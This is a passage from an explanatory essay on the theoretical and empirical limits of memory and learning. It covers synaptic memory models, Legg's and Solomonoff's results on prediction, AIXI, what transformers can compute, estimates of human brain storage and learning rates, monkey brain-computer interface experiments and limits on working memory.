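With N synapses, the other memories create random noise of about 1/√N, and the memory is readable only while its fraction exceeds that noise. Its lifetime therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. If q is one half, a memory stored in a million synapses survives about nine further memories, and one stored in a trillion survives about nineteen.

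Synapses that change less readily keep memories longer. The longest lifetime comes from setting q to about 2.7/√N, and a million synapses then preserve a memory through about 370 later ones. But at that setting even a new memory is only 2.7 times as strong as the noise, however many synapses there are. Giving each synapse more levels of strength also helps, but Fusi reports that m levels multiply the lifetime by at most about m<sup>2</sup> and do not remove its logarithmic dependence on N.

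In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) found a much better rule by giving each synapse several internal processes that run at different speeds. They compare the synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, so adding liquid strengthens the synapse and removing it weakens it. Each beaker is twice the size of the one before, and the tubes get narrower along the row. A change soon spreads out of the first beaker, but it lingers in the larger ones and flows back from them.

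In this model a memory fades as 1/√t, and its lifetime grows as N/log N, which is nearly linear. New memories are also strong, at about √N times the noise. In the best earlier models with limited synapses, lifetime grew only as √N. For 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, roughly the number in a human brain, Benna and Fusi estimate a potential gain of almost ten million times. The number of beakers needed grows only with the logarithm of the lifetime.

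Memories can't fade much more slowly than 1/√t, where t is their age. The strength of a synapse is the sum of its past changes, each shrunk by a factor that depends on its age, and the spread of that sum depends on the squares of those factors. If the factors are 1/√t, their squares add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the harmonic series that Yampolskiy used against Walsh. This series grows so slowly that a synapse with a modest range can hold the sum. If memories fade by a slower power law, the squares add up too fast and the synapse hits its limits.

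Fusi also cites a theorem by Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli that memories stored in N synapses, each with M internal states, can't have a lifetime longer than about M√N. Adding more synapses of the same kind therefore brings diminishing returns, and doing better requires more complex synapses.

The figure for the human brain is probably optimistic. It assumes that an ideal observer can read every synapse directly and that strengthening and weakening stay in balance. The model performs drastically worse when they don't. N also includes only synapses that vary independently. A fully connected network of 1,000 units has a million connections, but Fusi counts only about 1,000 as independent, because all the units receive nearly the same inputs.

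Even a well-preserved memory may be hard to retrieve. People who study a long list of random words can recognise many more of them than they can recall unprompted. Fusi describes a model from Misha Tsodyks's group in which each recalled word leads to the one whose representation in the brain overlaps with it most, until the process enters a loop. From a list of p words, the model recalls about √(3πp/2), which is 22 words out of 100 and 69 out of 1,000. Fusi reports that this formula, which has no adjustable parameters, accurately predicted how many words people recalled from long lists.

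### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

In a 2006 paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the computer scientist Shane Legg proved a limit that doesn't depend on the kind of network. It applies to programs that try to predict the next bit of an endless sequence. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An endless string of zeros has a very low complexity, while a sequence that begins with a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one.

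Legg's theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n:

K(predictor) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor.

For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every bit. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program that generates the sequence is just the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Any predictor with complexity well below n must therefore fail on some sequence with complexity below n.

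Legg also shows that a predictor needs little more complexity than this. A predictor of about 1,021 bits plus a constant can learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits. It runs all the programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and copies one that has matched the sequence so far.

The theorem holds even for a predictor with unlimited time, storage and data, so more of these cannot remove the limit. Legg also proves that some individual sequences cannot be learned by any predictor much simpler than the sequence, however much data it receives. But simple predictors can still learn many complex things. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning, and a slightly longer program can learn every repeating sequence. A mind can therefore know far more than its original design contained. The theorem also sets no single limit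 for all enhanced minds, because a more complex predictor can always learn more sequences.

Very powerful predictors are hard to study mathematically. Legg finds that predictors beyond a certain level exist, but that nobody working within a given system of mathematics can prove that a particular program is one of them. The obstacle is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that such a system can't prove.

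### The best possible learner

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a method that can learn every sequence a program could generate. It starts with all programs and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It discards programs whose output doesn't match the data and predicts the next bit from the combined weight of the rest.

A simplified version, which always picks the bit with more weight behind it, shows why this works so well. The weights start with a total of at most 1. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong bit and disappears. The correct program has a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, which never disappears, so

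number of mistakes ≤ K

If the shortest program that generates the data is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff's method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even over an infinite sequence. Bennett (2023) gives the bound as a multiple of K, the length of that shortest program, and adds that changing the programming language changes the number of mistakes only by a constant (*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*).

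This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, because no computer can run Solomonoff's method. Running it would require determining which programs will eventually produce another bit, and no program can do that in every case.

Even this ideal learner needs data. If someone chooses 1,000 bits by tossing a fair coin, any predictor will get 500 of them wrong on average. The same goes for 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts about an unfamiliar planet. Evidence can also fit several theories, so even after seeing a billion zeros, no learner can be certain that the next bit will be 0.

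A learner that acts as well as predicts has a similar theoretical maximum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describe an ideal agent named AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates these weights as it observes the world. It then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, the zero-to-one scale that Hutter uses for intelligence:

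score of an agent = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(μ)

Here K(μ) is the complexity of the environment and V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, scaled so that it never exceeds 1.

Since AIXI is incomputable, real agents can only approach its score. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms are guaranteed to get closer with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain. AIXI is also the best only on average, so a specialised program could beat it on a particular set of tasks.

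Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It could measure the world only with finite precision and would have to wait for the results of any experiment it couldn't simulate. They admit, though, that we can't tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

Bennett raises a deeper objection to treating AIXI as the maximum. AIXI's rank depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, so this ceiling, like the one in chess, depends partly on the scale. The choice of language matters little for a predictor, but an agent may never recover from a bad one. Suppose the language has a very short description of a world in which leaving the room is fatal. AIXI might then stay in the room forever and never collect evidence that leaving is safe.

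### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Solomonoff's method and AIXI have unlimited computing power, but a real system has a limited amount for each step. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process all the words of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that in a single pass, with realistic limits on its numerical precision, such a network can solve only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can also solve. Most experts believe these circuits can't solve some problems that require many steps in order, though nobody had proved this at the time.

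One such problem is a shell game with five cups. The model reads which cup hides a ball, followed by a list of swaps, and must find where the ball ends up. If the experts are right about the circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this in one pass for lists of every length.

The task becomes easy if the network can record where the ball is after each swap and read this record back, because each pass then handles only one swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this works for any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, as long as the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time,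 the usual standard for a manageable problem.

Extra layers can also help. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that for problems like the shell game, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds, and a million take about twenty.

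A fixed network that can write notes and take unlimited steps can carry out any computation, because the notes serve as the pencil and paper in the argument about universality. They also give it storage beyond its weights. Legg's theorem still applies, since it already allows unlimited storage. These results show only that the right weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Random patterns and worst cases

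The capacities of the memory networks, from Hopfield's to Benna and Fusi's, assume random, unrelated patterns. The perceptron's limit of 2N is also a guarantee for typical cases, according to *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025). If the labels can be anything, Cover's theorem guarantees storage of only N examples.

Real experiences resemble one another, which can raise or lower the capacity. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* reports that a perceptron can store more patterns when they are correlated. But *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* finds that the capacity can fall below 2N if similar patterns require different answers, as when someone has to tell an edible mushroom from a poisonous lookalike. Fusi defends the assumption of randomness by arguing that an efficient memory would store only what is new in each experience,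 which has little in common with older memories.

Similarity between stored patterns can also let a network learn a pattern it was never given. Stojnic's 2026 paper analyses a Hopfield network that stores several corrupted copies of each of many original patterns, but not the originals. Within limits that depend on the number and quality of the copies, the network settles close to the originals. Counting the stored patterns would not capture this kind of learning, in which a network forms one general pattern from many examples.

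Legg's theorem and the limits on transformers are worst-case results. They prove that a given learner will fail on some sequence or some long input, but not that anyone cares about that sequence or input. Merrill and Sabharwal's result, for example, is compatible with a transformer that follows the ball correctly through ten thousand swaps in one pass and fails only in some longer game. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about computational limits in general, since approximate methods often do well with far less computing power than the worst case requires.

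## How much a human brain stores

Researchers have estimated the storage capacity of a real brain in two ways, since the capacity theorems don't give a figure for one. Psychologists test how much people retain, which gives a rough minimum of about a billion bits over a lifetime. Anatomists count synapses and the strengths each one can take, which gives something closer to a maximum, at several hundred trillion bits.

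### What people retain

The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate from behaviour in 1986. As Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, because even a vague memory can be enough to pick the right answer. To account for guessing, he often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material.

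The amount people remembered, converted into bits and divided by the study time, came to about two bits per second, whatever the material. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day would learn about 3 billion bits in 70 years. Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over a billion bits and thinks this is probably right only to within a factor of ten. The estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

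The psychologist Lionel Standing had already looked for a limit on memory for pictures in *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973). He showed students slides for five seconds each. About two days later, the students saw pairs of slides, one old and one new, and chose the one that looked more familiar. Different groups studied sets of 20 to 10,000 slides, and the largest set took five days.

The five students who viewed all 10,000 pictures made an average of 27.2 mistakes in 160 pairs, so they were right 83 percent of the time. Someone who is guessing gets half the pairs right, so each mistake implies one lucky guess, for a total of 54.4 guesses, or 34 percent of the pairs. The students had apparently remembered the other 66 percent, which corresponds to 6,600 pictures.

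Across all the groups, people shown ten times as many pictures remembered about 8.5 times as many, so the returns diminished but showed no sign of a ceiling. They diminished even more slowly with especially striking pictures, and Standing extrapolated that a person who saw a million of these would retain 731,400. Nobody has tried this, and at the same pace it would take 65 days of continuous viewing. Standing found even the 10,000 "extremely gruelling and unpleasant", and suspected that fatigue caused some of the decline.

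The students' score is compatible with very different amounts of storage, depending on what the brain keeps. Suppose it stores a random string of bits as a code for each picture, and a new picture seems familiar if its code happens to match a stored one. To produce the students' error rate, the codes would have to be about 15 bits long. That is about three bits per second of viewing, close to Landauer's rate. But computer scientists know more compact schemes that could match the students' score with fewer than two bits per picture, because the task is only to tell old pictures from new ones.

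The test may also have been too easy. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the old and new pictures looked quite different, so remembering a short verbal description of each might have been enough. Standing's own results also depended heavily on the form of the test. After students saw 200 pictures, their recognition scores suggested that they had retained 175, but they could describe only about 52 from memory.

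In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues made the choices harder. They showed adults 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. People chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the alternative was a different kind of object, 88 percent when it was another object of the same kind, and 87 percent when it was the same object in a different state or pose. After Standing's correction for guessing, even the last score corresponds to 1,850 remembered objects. On the random-code assumption, the first score implies about 14 bits per object, and telling similar objects apart takes a few more.

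*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* extends the finding to children, who have had much less practice at telling objects apart. But a 2021 review, *Keeping it real*, notes that other kinds of test have suggested a smaller capacity, though with no significant loss of detail in the memories that remain.

A good memory for pictures is also different from intelligence. One of Standing's volunteers, a gifted mathematician who reported almost no mental imagery, retained only about 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures, compared with a typical 770.

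Language allows a different kind of estimate, because adults have built up their knowledge of it over years. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) added up the information an English speaker has to learn about sounds, word forms, word meanings, word frequencies and grammar. They measured each item in bits, according to how much learning it reduces uncertainty. For example, learning which of 1,024 equally likely meanings a word has provides ten bits, because narrowing 1,024 possibilities to one takes ten halvings.

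"Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" gives a best guess of 12.5 million bits for a first language, mostly for the meanings of words and very little for grammar. Over 18 years, that is about 1,900 bits a day, which would take 16 minutes to learn at Landauer's rate of about two bits a second. The total is a rough calculation because it depends heavily on how finely one divides up possible meanings. Even so, a first language would use up a billion bits only if the estimate were about 80 times too low.

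### Counting the sizes of synapses

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores lasting memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses. Stronger synapses are usually larger, so the number of sizes a synapse can reliably take limits how much it can store.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured how precisely learning sets a synapse's size in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a small piece of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form memories. In a few places, one nerve fibre connected twice to the same branch of another cell. The two synapses in such a pair had the same history of signals, so a perfectly precise learning rule would have made them the same size. Any difference in size shows how imprecise the rule is.

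The pairs were nearly identical in size, although synapses in general varied about sixtyfold. A sixtyfold range has room for about 26 steps of 17 percent each. A synapse with 26 distinguishable sizes can store 4.7 bits, because 2<sup>4.7</sup> is about 26.

Later estimates are somewhat lower. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues, including several researchers from the original study, used a different statistical method and found 24 sizes, or between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) gives only 1.9 to 3.4 bits for synapses from several mammalian brains, or between 4 and 10 sizes. Its figure for rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and it attributes the difference from the higher estimates to the method of calculation. Even the lowest estimate is within a factor of 2.5 of the original 4.7 bits.

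The number of synapses is less certain. Merkle cites estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> for the human brain. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the usual round figure of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would store 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or about 59 terabytes, assuming that human synapses resemble those of rats. *Evolution of the human brain*, a 2014 review, quotes a much lower anatomical estimate of 1.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 10<sup>13</sup> bits. The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early estimate of 10<sup>20</sup> bits, but he counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime, most of which surely leave no memory.

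All these totals, like Benna and Fusi's figure for the human brain, assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) points out that a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its own cells, and may recover far less than such an observer could, as a Hopfield network does under Hebb's rule.

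Counting only synapse sizes could also miss some storage. A brain can grow new synapses, and their locations carry information. A choice between 1,024 possible places can store ten bits, about twice as much as a synapse's size.

### The ten bits per second estimate

How soon a brain fills up depends on how fast it takes in information. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at only about ten bits per second. They work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only the differences that matter to the task.

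An expert typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. This gives ten bits per second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count, since it leaves the text unchanged. (Most people are slower. The New York Times (2024) reports an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about four bits per second.)

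| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |

These are all performances by champions. Some other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey are faster, including reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50, so ten bits per second is a rough order of magnitude and not a fixed limit. It is still tiny next to the 1.6 billion bits per second that they estimate the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

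Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because speech at a pace listeners can comfortably follow is only slightly faster than typing, and inspecting a cube needs hardly any movement. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister writes that the brain can change from moment to moment which ten bits it extracts, as when a driver glances from a mirror to the speedometer. He suggests that this rapid switching might be why the brain needs so many neurons.

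People with photographic memories would be a more serious problem for the estimate. In a 1970 report, one person seemed to memorise patterns of 10,000 random dots after viewing each for two minutes, which is close to 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the result because no supporting study has appeared since. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities from memory after a helicopter flight. If he remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned 10,000 bits, or only about four bits per second over a 45-minute flight.

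The main dispute is over unconscious processing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He has since co-written a reply called *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the omission is partly a matter of definition, because the rate counts only distinctions that change a task's outcome.

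This objection matters less for memory than for movement. A person who trips may use a lot of information in half a second and keep almost none of it. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. But people also have to learn to walk, and nobody seems to have measured how many bits such a skill takes up.

Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain could take in a lot of information unconsciously during development. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex partly adapted. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so a brain that learns this narrower range takes in log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits. The argument is good for simple visual statistics, which are much the same in every part of a scene, but weaker for everything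 a brain might learn unconsciously. Zheng and Meister accept that some faster route is conceivable.

A typist can copy a page and remember none of it, so typing speed doesn't measure storage either. The memory contests are more relevant, but they test champions after only minutes, and nobody knows how many of the digits or cards they still remember years later. For lasting memories in ordinary people, ten bits per second is probably too high, and Landauer's estimate of two may be closer.

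### How long a brain would take to fill

A person taking in ten bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would accumulate about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add at most 0.8 gigabytes for everything the genome could specify about the brain. The total is about a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could theoretically hold.

The time to fill all of them is

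4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 4.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> seconds

which is about 1.5 million years. But a brain also needs synapses for seeing, moving and breathing. It may keep the same memory in many places, and its learning rules may use synapses inefficiently. If only a thousandth of the capacity is usable for lasting memories, the time falls to about 1,500 years.

| Share of capacity usable for lasting memories | Time to fill at 10 bits per second | Time to fill at 2 bits per second |
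|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.5 million years | 7.4 million years |
| One hundredth | 15,000 years | 74,000 years |
| One thousandth | 1,500 years | 7,400 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 150 years | 740 years |

The answer depends mostly on what share of the brain's capacity is usable, which nobody has measured. The thousandth used in this calculation is only an illustration. The other inputs are at least estimates of things people have tried to measure. The measurements of synapse size differ by a factor of about 2.5, the two learning rates by a factor of five, and the synapse counts by a factor of a hundred. The range in the table includes Vinge's few thousand years, but also figures hundreds of times longer. For a brain to fill up after 3,000 years at ten bits per second, about one part in 500 of its capacity would have to be usable.

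The calculation also assumes that synapses store lasting memories, which not everyone accepts. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, Cook (2026) collects evidence against this assumption. In the hippocampus, most of the small spines that carry synapses are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis.

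The first point may be less damaging than it looks, because many neuroscientists think that the hippocampus passes long-term memories on to other parts of the brain. The fruit fly result is harder to explain. Cook speculates that neurons could store memories in the molecular machinery that controls their genes. If something like this is true, the number of synapses might have little to do with how much a brain can remember.

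Even if synapses do hold memories, each memory probably involves many synapses that also contribute to other memories, so a person can't retrieve the size of one synapse as a memory. Microscopy can show that a synapse has 26 possible sizes, but not how many of those differences affect what a person remembers.

No experiment has found a person whose long-term memory was full, though behaviour might show such a limit directly. If memory were full, new learning would overwrite even material that the person knew well and often used. To detect this, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and test both what they learned and what they forgot. Ordinary forgetting does not show that memory is full, because young people forget too. Standing's students were only 18 to 25 and still forgot about a third of the 10,000 pictures within days. Slower recall in old age is not enough evidence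 either, because it could have other causes.

A person's memory could also become too slow to use before it filled up. In another of Standing's experiments, students took 0.71 seconds to decide whether they had seen a picture after studying five pictures, and 0.99 seconds after studying 160. On the curve Standing fitted to these times, the response time doubles when the number of pictures grows about 3,000-fold. If that held for much larger collections, an immortal person's memory would stay fast enough to use for a very long time, but the experiment stopped at 160 pictures.

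## What existing brain wiring allows to be learned

A brain with plenty of free storage might still be unable to learn a skill if its wiring can't produce the activity the skill requires. This is hard to test with ordinary skills, because nobody knows exactly which nerve cells a tennis serve depends on, or what they would have to do differently to improve it. A brain-computer interface avoids this problem. It records the activity of nerve cells and uses it to control something, such as a cursor on a screen, and the experimenter decides how that activity moves the cursor.

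An animal that fails to learn a task in an afternoon may just need more time, or it may be unable to learn the task with any amount of practice. A longer experiment can show that learning is slow, but no experiment, however long, can show by itself that learning is impossible.

### Moving a cursor with familiar and unfamiliar activity

In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets using their brain activity, while their arms stayed almost still. Electrodes in the brain region that controls the arm recorded 85 to 91 signals, called neural units, and a computer turned these into cursor movements. A monkey got juice if the cursor reached the target within 7.5 seconds.

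The activity of different nerve cells is correlated. Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with two cells that receive the same input, so they always fire faster or slower together, and the cursor moves right when their combined activity rises. If the experimenter reverses this rule, the monkey only has to learn that a familiar pattern now moves the cursor the other way. But if the cursor now moves right only when one cell is more active than the other, the monkey needs a pattern that its wiring doesn't normally produce.

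The real experiment worked the same way with more cells. Each day the team used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find ten patterns that captured most of how the units varied together. The range of activity that combinations of these patterns can produce is called the intrinsic manifold. The computer reduced the activity of all the units to ten numbers, one for the strength of each pattern, and then converted those numbers into a cursor velocity. The monkeys could use this mapping well from the start, typically reaching a target in about a second.

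The team then changed the mapping without warning. On some days it shuffled the ten numbers before they were converted to velocity, so that each pattern moved the cursor the way a different pattern had before. The monkeys could master this mapping with familiar patterns. On other days the team shuffled the units before the computer identified the patterns, as if someone had swapped the wires from the electrodes, so good control required new patterns.

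One monkey had 600 attempts at each new mapping and the other had 400. The team scored learning from 0 (no improvement on the first 50 attempts) to 1 (a full return to the monkey's earlier performance), based on how often the monkey hit the target and how long it took. They used the best block of 50 attempts, so luck alone could push a score above 0 for either kind of mapping. The monkeys generally regained good control in 42 sessions with familiar patterns, but their performance mostly stayed poor in more than 50 sessions that needed new patterns.

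When the original mapping came back, the monkeys were briefly worse at it if they had been practising mappings that used familiar patterns. They had no such trouble after practising mappings that needed new patterns, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing from that practice. They also did not get better at learning new mappings over the course of the study.

The difference in learning remained when Sadtler and colleagues controlled for other ways the new-pattern mappings might have been harder. They chose mappings that were equally disruptive at first and that required similar changes from individual units. For one monkey, they also equalised the number of possible mappings of each type, in case the animal had been searching through a larger set of options.

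### Old patterns with new meanings

In 2018 most of the same researchers looked more closely at the mappings the monkeys had learned. They compared the units' activity before and after learning in 48 sessions, including some with a third monkey.

Under the new mapping, the monkeys produced nearly the same collection of patterns as before but used them for different movements. The best strategy would have been to produce stronger versions of whichever patterns now moved the cursor fastest. These stronger patterns would all have stayed within the intrinsic manifold and within what the cells could physically do.

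This left the monkeys slower than they had been with the original mapping, although they improved a lot. A calculation that assumed they could use only their old patterns predicted roughly this speed. Faster hits earned more juice per minute, and the researchers found no larger changes in sessions where the pressure to find new patterns was greater. Both facts count against the possibility that the monkeys had little reason to improve further because slow hits still earned juice.

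A related experiment suggests that this kind of relearning doesn't have to displace what the animal already knows. When monkeys returned to a familiar mapping after learning a new one, their neural activity suited the new mapping better than it had before, yet they performed just as well on the familiar one.

### New patterns after a week

Sadtler and colleagues had suspected that their monkeys might do better with several days of practice. The same group tested this in 2019, again with around 90 units and a mapping that needed patterns the monkey did not have at the start. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, the animal learned to control the cursor after a week, with several practice sessions and "a bit of coaching". Its brain was producing new patterns, and the experimenters knew that these patterns moved the cursor because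 they had designed the mapping themselves.

The failures in the 2014 study were real, but a monkey can learn in a week to produce at least some of the brain activity that it can't learn to produce in an afternoon. The psychologically interesting limit is therefore on speed. Aaron Batista, a bioengineer and one of the group's leaders, had already said in a 2014 release from NICHD, a US health institute that helped fund the work, that the brain seems to constrain "the speed with which we learn new things".

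The result also shows why wiring needs to be distinguished from architecture. A monkey's existing connections limit what it can learn within a day, but a week of practice can get it past that limit without changing its architecture.

It is less clear what changed in the brain during that week. Steven Chase, another of the group's leaders, thinks that long practice builds new synaptic connections, but the electrodes recorded activity, not synapses. *Why the brain can only learn so much*, a news article from the Swedish technical university KTH, describes a mathematical model in which a new basic pattern requires "a massive – if not complete – rewiring" of the network. A week seems short for that much change, so either brains rewire faster than the model implies, or monkeys can acquire new patterns with less rewiring.

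An easier way to learn would be to change the signals that reach the motor cortex from elsewhere. According to a theory called re-aiming, a monkey that needs to move the cursor up might discover that thinking about reaching left now works. It would then search through only a few possible intentions instead of adjusting trillions of synapses, which would explain how it can learn some mappings within an hour. In computer simulations, adjusting just two commands to the motor cortex gave good control when familiar activity patterns were enough, but not when the task needed new ones. If the theory is right, the monkey's failures to learn other mappings quickly partly reflect how it searches for a solution, so they may be weak evidence of what its motor cortex could do with other input.

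*Neural constraints on learning* reports that the best number of patterns ranged from 4 to 16 on different days, and it makes no claim about the true number for the motor cortex. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions that brain activity may look simple in many experiments because the tasks are simple. A monkey that only moves a cursor in eight directions has little occasion to show everything its motor cortex can do. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two kinds of mapping, but it means the ten patterns aren't a complete list of the animal's abilities.

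### Activity that only runs forwards

The order of the patterns may be even harder to change than the patterns themselves. In Hopfield's memory network, each state leads to a particular next state, so activity follows one-way paths. In *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, Pecchia, a writer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an experiment that tested whether brains work this way. If a monkey's neural activity normally passed through patterns A, B and C on the way to a target, the task was in effect to pass through them in reverse. The monkey could already produce all three patterns, so only the order was new.

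The monkeys could see on a screen how their activity was changing and were rewarded for changing it in the right way, but they couldn't reverse the sequence. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) adds that they also failed when the task was to leave the usual path sideways, and quotes Batista as calling it "nearly impossible" for them. Pecchia quotes Byron Yu, who led the work with Batista, as saying more cautiously that the sequences are obligatory "on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

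Yu's wording seems better because the group's 2014 monkeys also failed for an hour or two, but produced new patterns after longer training. The same might happen with reversed sequences. In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the experiment, Orsborn (2025) likewise says only that the sequences "cannot change rapidly".

The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) cites evidence that the basic dynamics of the motor cortex can stay the same for weeks or months, even as the electrodes pick up different cells. This isn't evidence that the dynamics can't change, because the brain may have had no reason to change them.

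The findings probably apply to people as well. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) reports that a new publication has confirmed the 2014 result in humans. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, people made cursor movements lasting from a fraction of a second to several seconds. During the long movements, their motor cortex settled into a steady state and stayed there until the cursor arrived, possibly because other parts of the brain kept sending it signals. If so, a limit measured in the motor cortex depends on more than that area's own wiring.

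None of these experiments found something that a brain could never learn. It is easy to design an impossible task, such as a mapping that works only if a cell fires ten thousand times a second, which no nerve cell can do. But Sadtler and colleagues were studying which possible patterns are hard to learn, so they chose mappings that didn't require any unit to fire outside the range they had already observed.

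Moving a cursor is also very different from doing physics. Sadtler's team speculated that creative work that recombines familiar ideas might use existing patterns of neural activity, while inventing a new kind of idea might need patterns outside them. That would connect the findings to Chomsky's and McGinn's claims about concepts that humans can't form, but none of these studies measured ideas. Gurnani (2026) notes that trained artificial networks can reuse their existing dynamics when they learn a similar task, but says it is unclear whether the dynamics of real brains play the same role in what animals learn next.

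### How much a person can think about at once

Working memory, the few items a mind can hold and combine at once, is more obviously connected to reasoning. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in a 2001 review that adults can hold only about four items when they cannot rehearse or group them.

One common test briefly shows a set of coloured squares, then shows one of them again and asks whether its colour has changed. If a person remembers K of the N squares, the tested square is among them with probability K/N. Otherwise the person guesses, and guesses "changed" equally often whether or not it has. Subtracting the wrong "changed" answers from the right ones therefore removes the guesses:

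K = N × (share of changes noticed − share of false alarms)

With eight squares, someone who notices 75 percent of changes and raises a false alarm in 25 percent of trials without a change has a K of 4.

Holding four colours in mind is different from understanding how four things depend on each other. The psychologist Graeme Halford measures the difficulty of a thought by its relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate in a single step. "Larger than" relates two things, and addition relates three: two numbers and their sum.

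In 2005 Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can consider at once. They gave 30 academics graphs of made-up data and asked them to fill in the gaps in sentences describing the graphs. For example, a graph might show that people prefer hot coffee to cold, and that this preference is stronger in winter than in summer. That relates two variables, temperature and season. If the difference between the seasons is larger for adults than for children, age is a third variable. The reader can't consider these variables one at a time, because the effect of each depends on the others.

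The academics were less accurate and slower with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance.

The experiment used only one task and didn't test whether months of practice would help. But the participants already had years of education and experience with abstract thought, and they still had not reached five. Of all the limits in this section, this one seems the most likely to come from the architecture of the human mind, though the evidence falls well short of proving that nobody could learn to overcome it.

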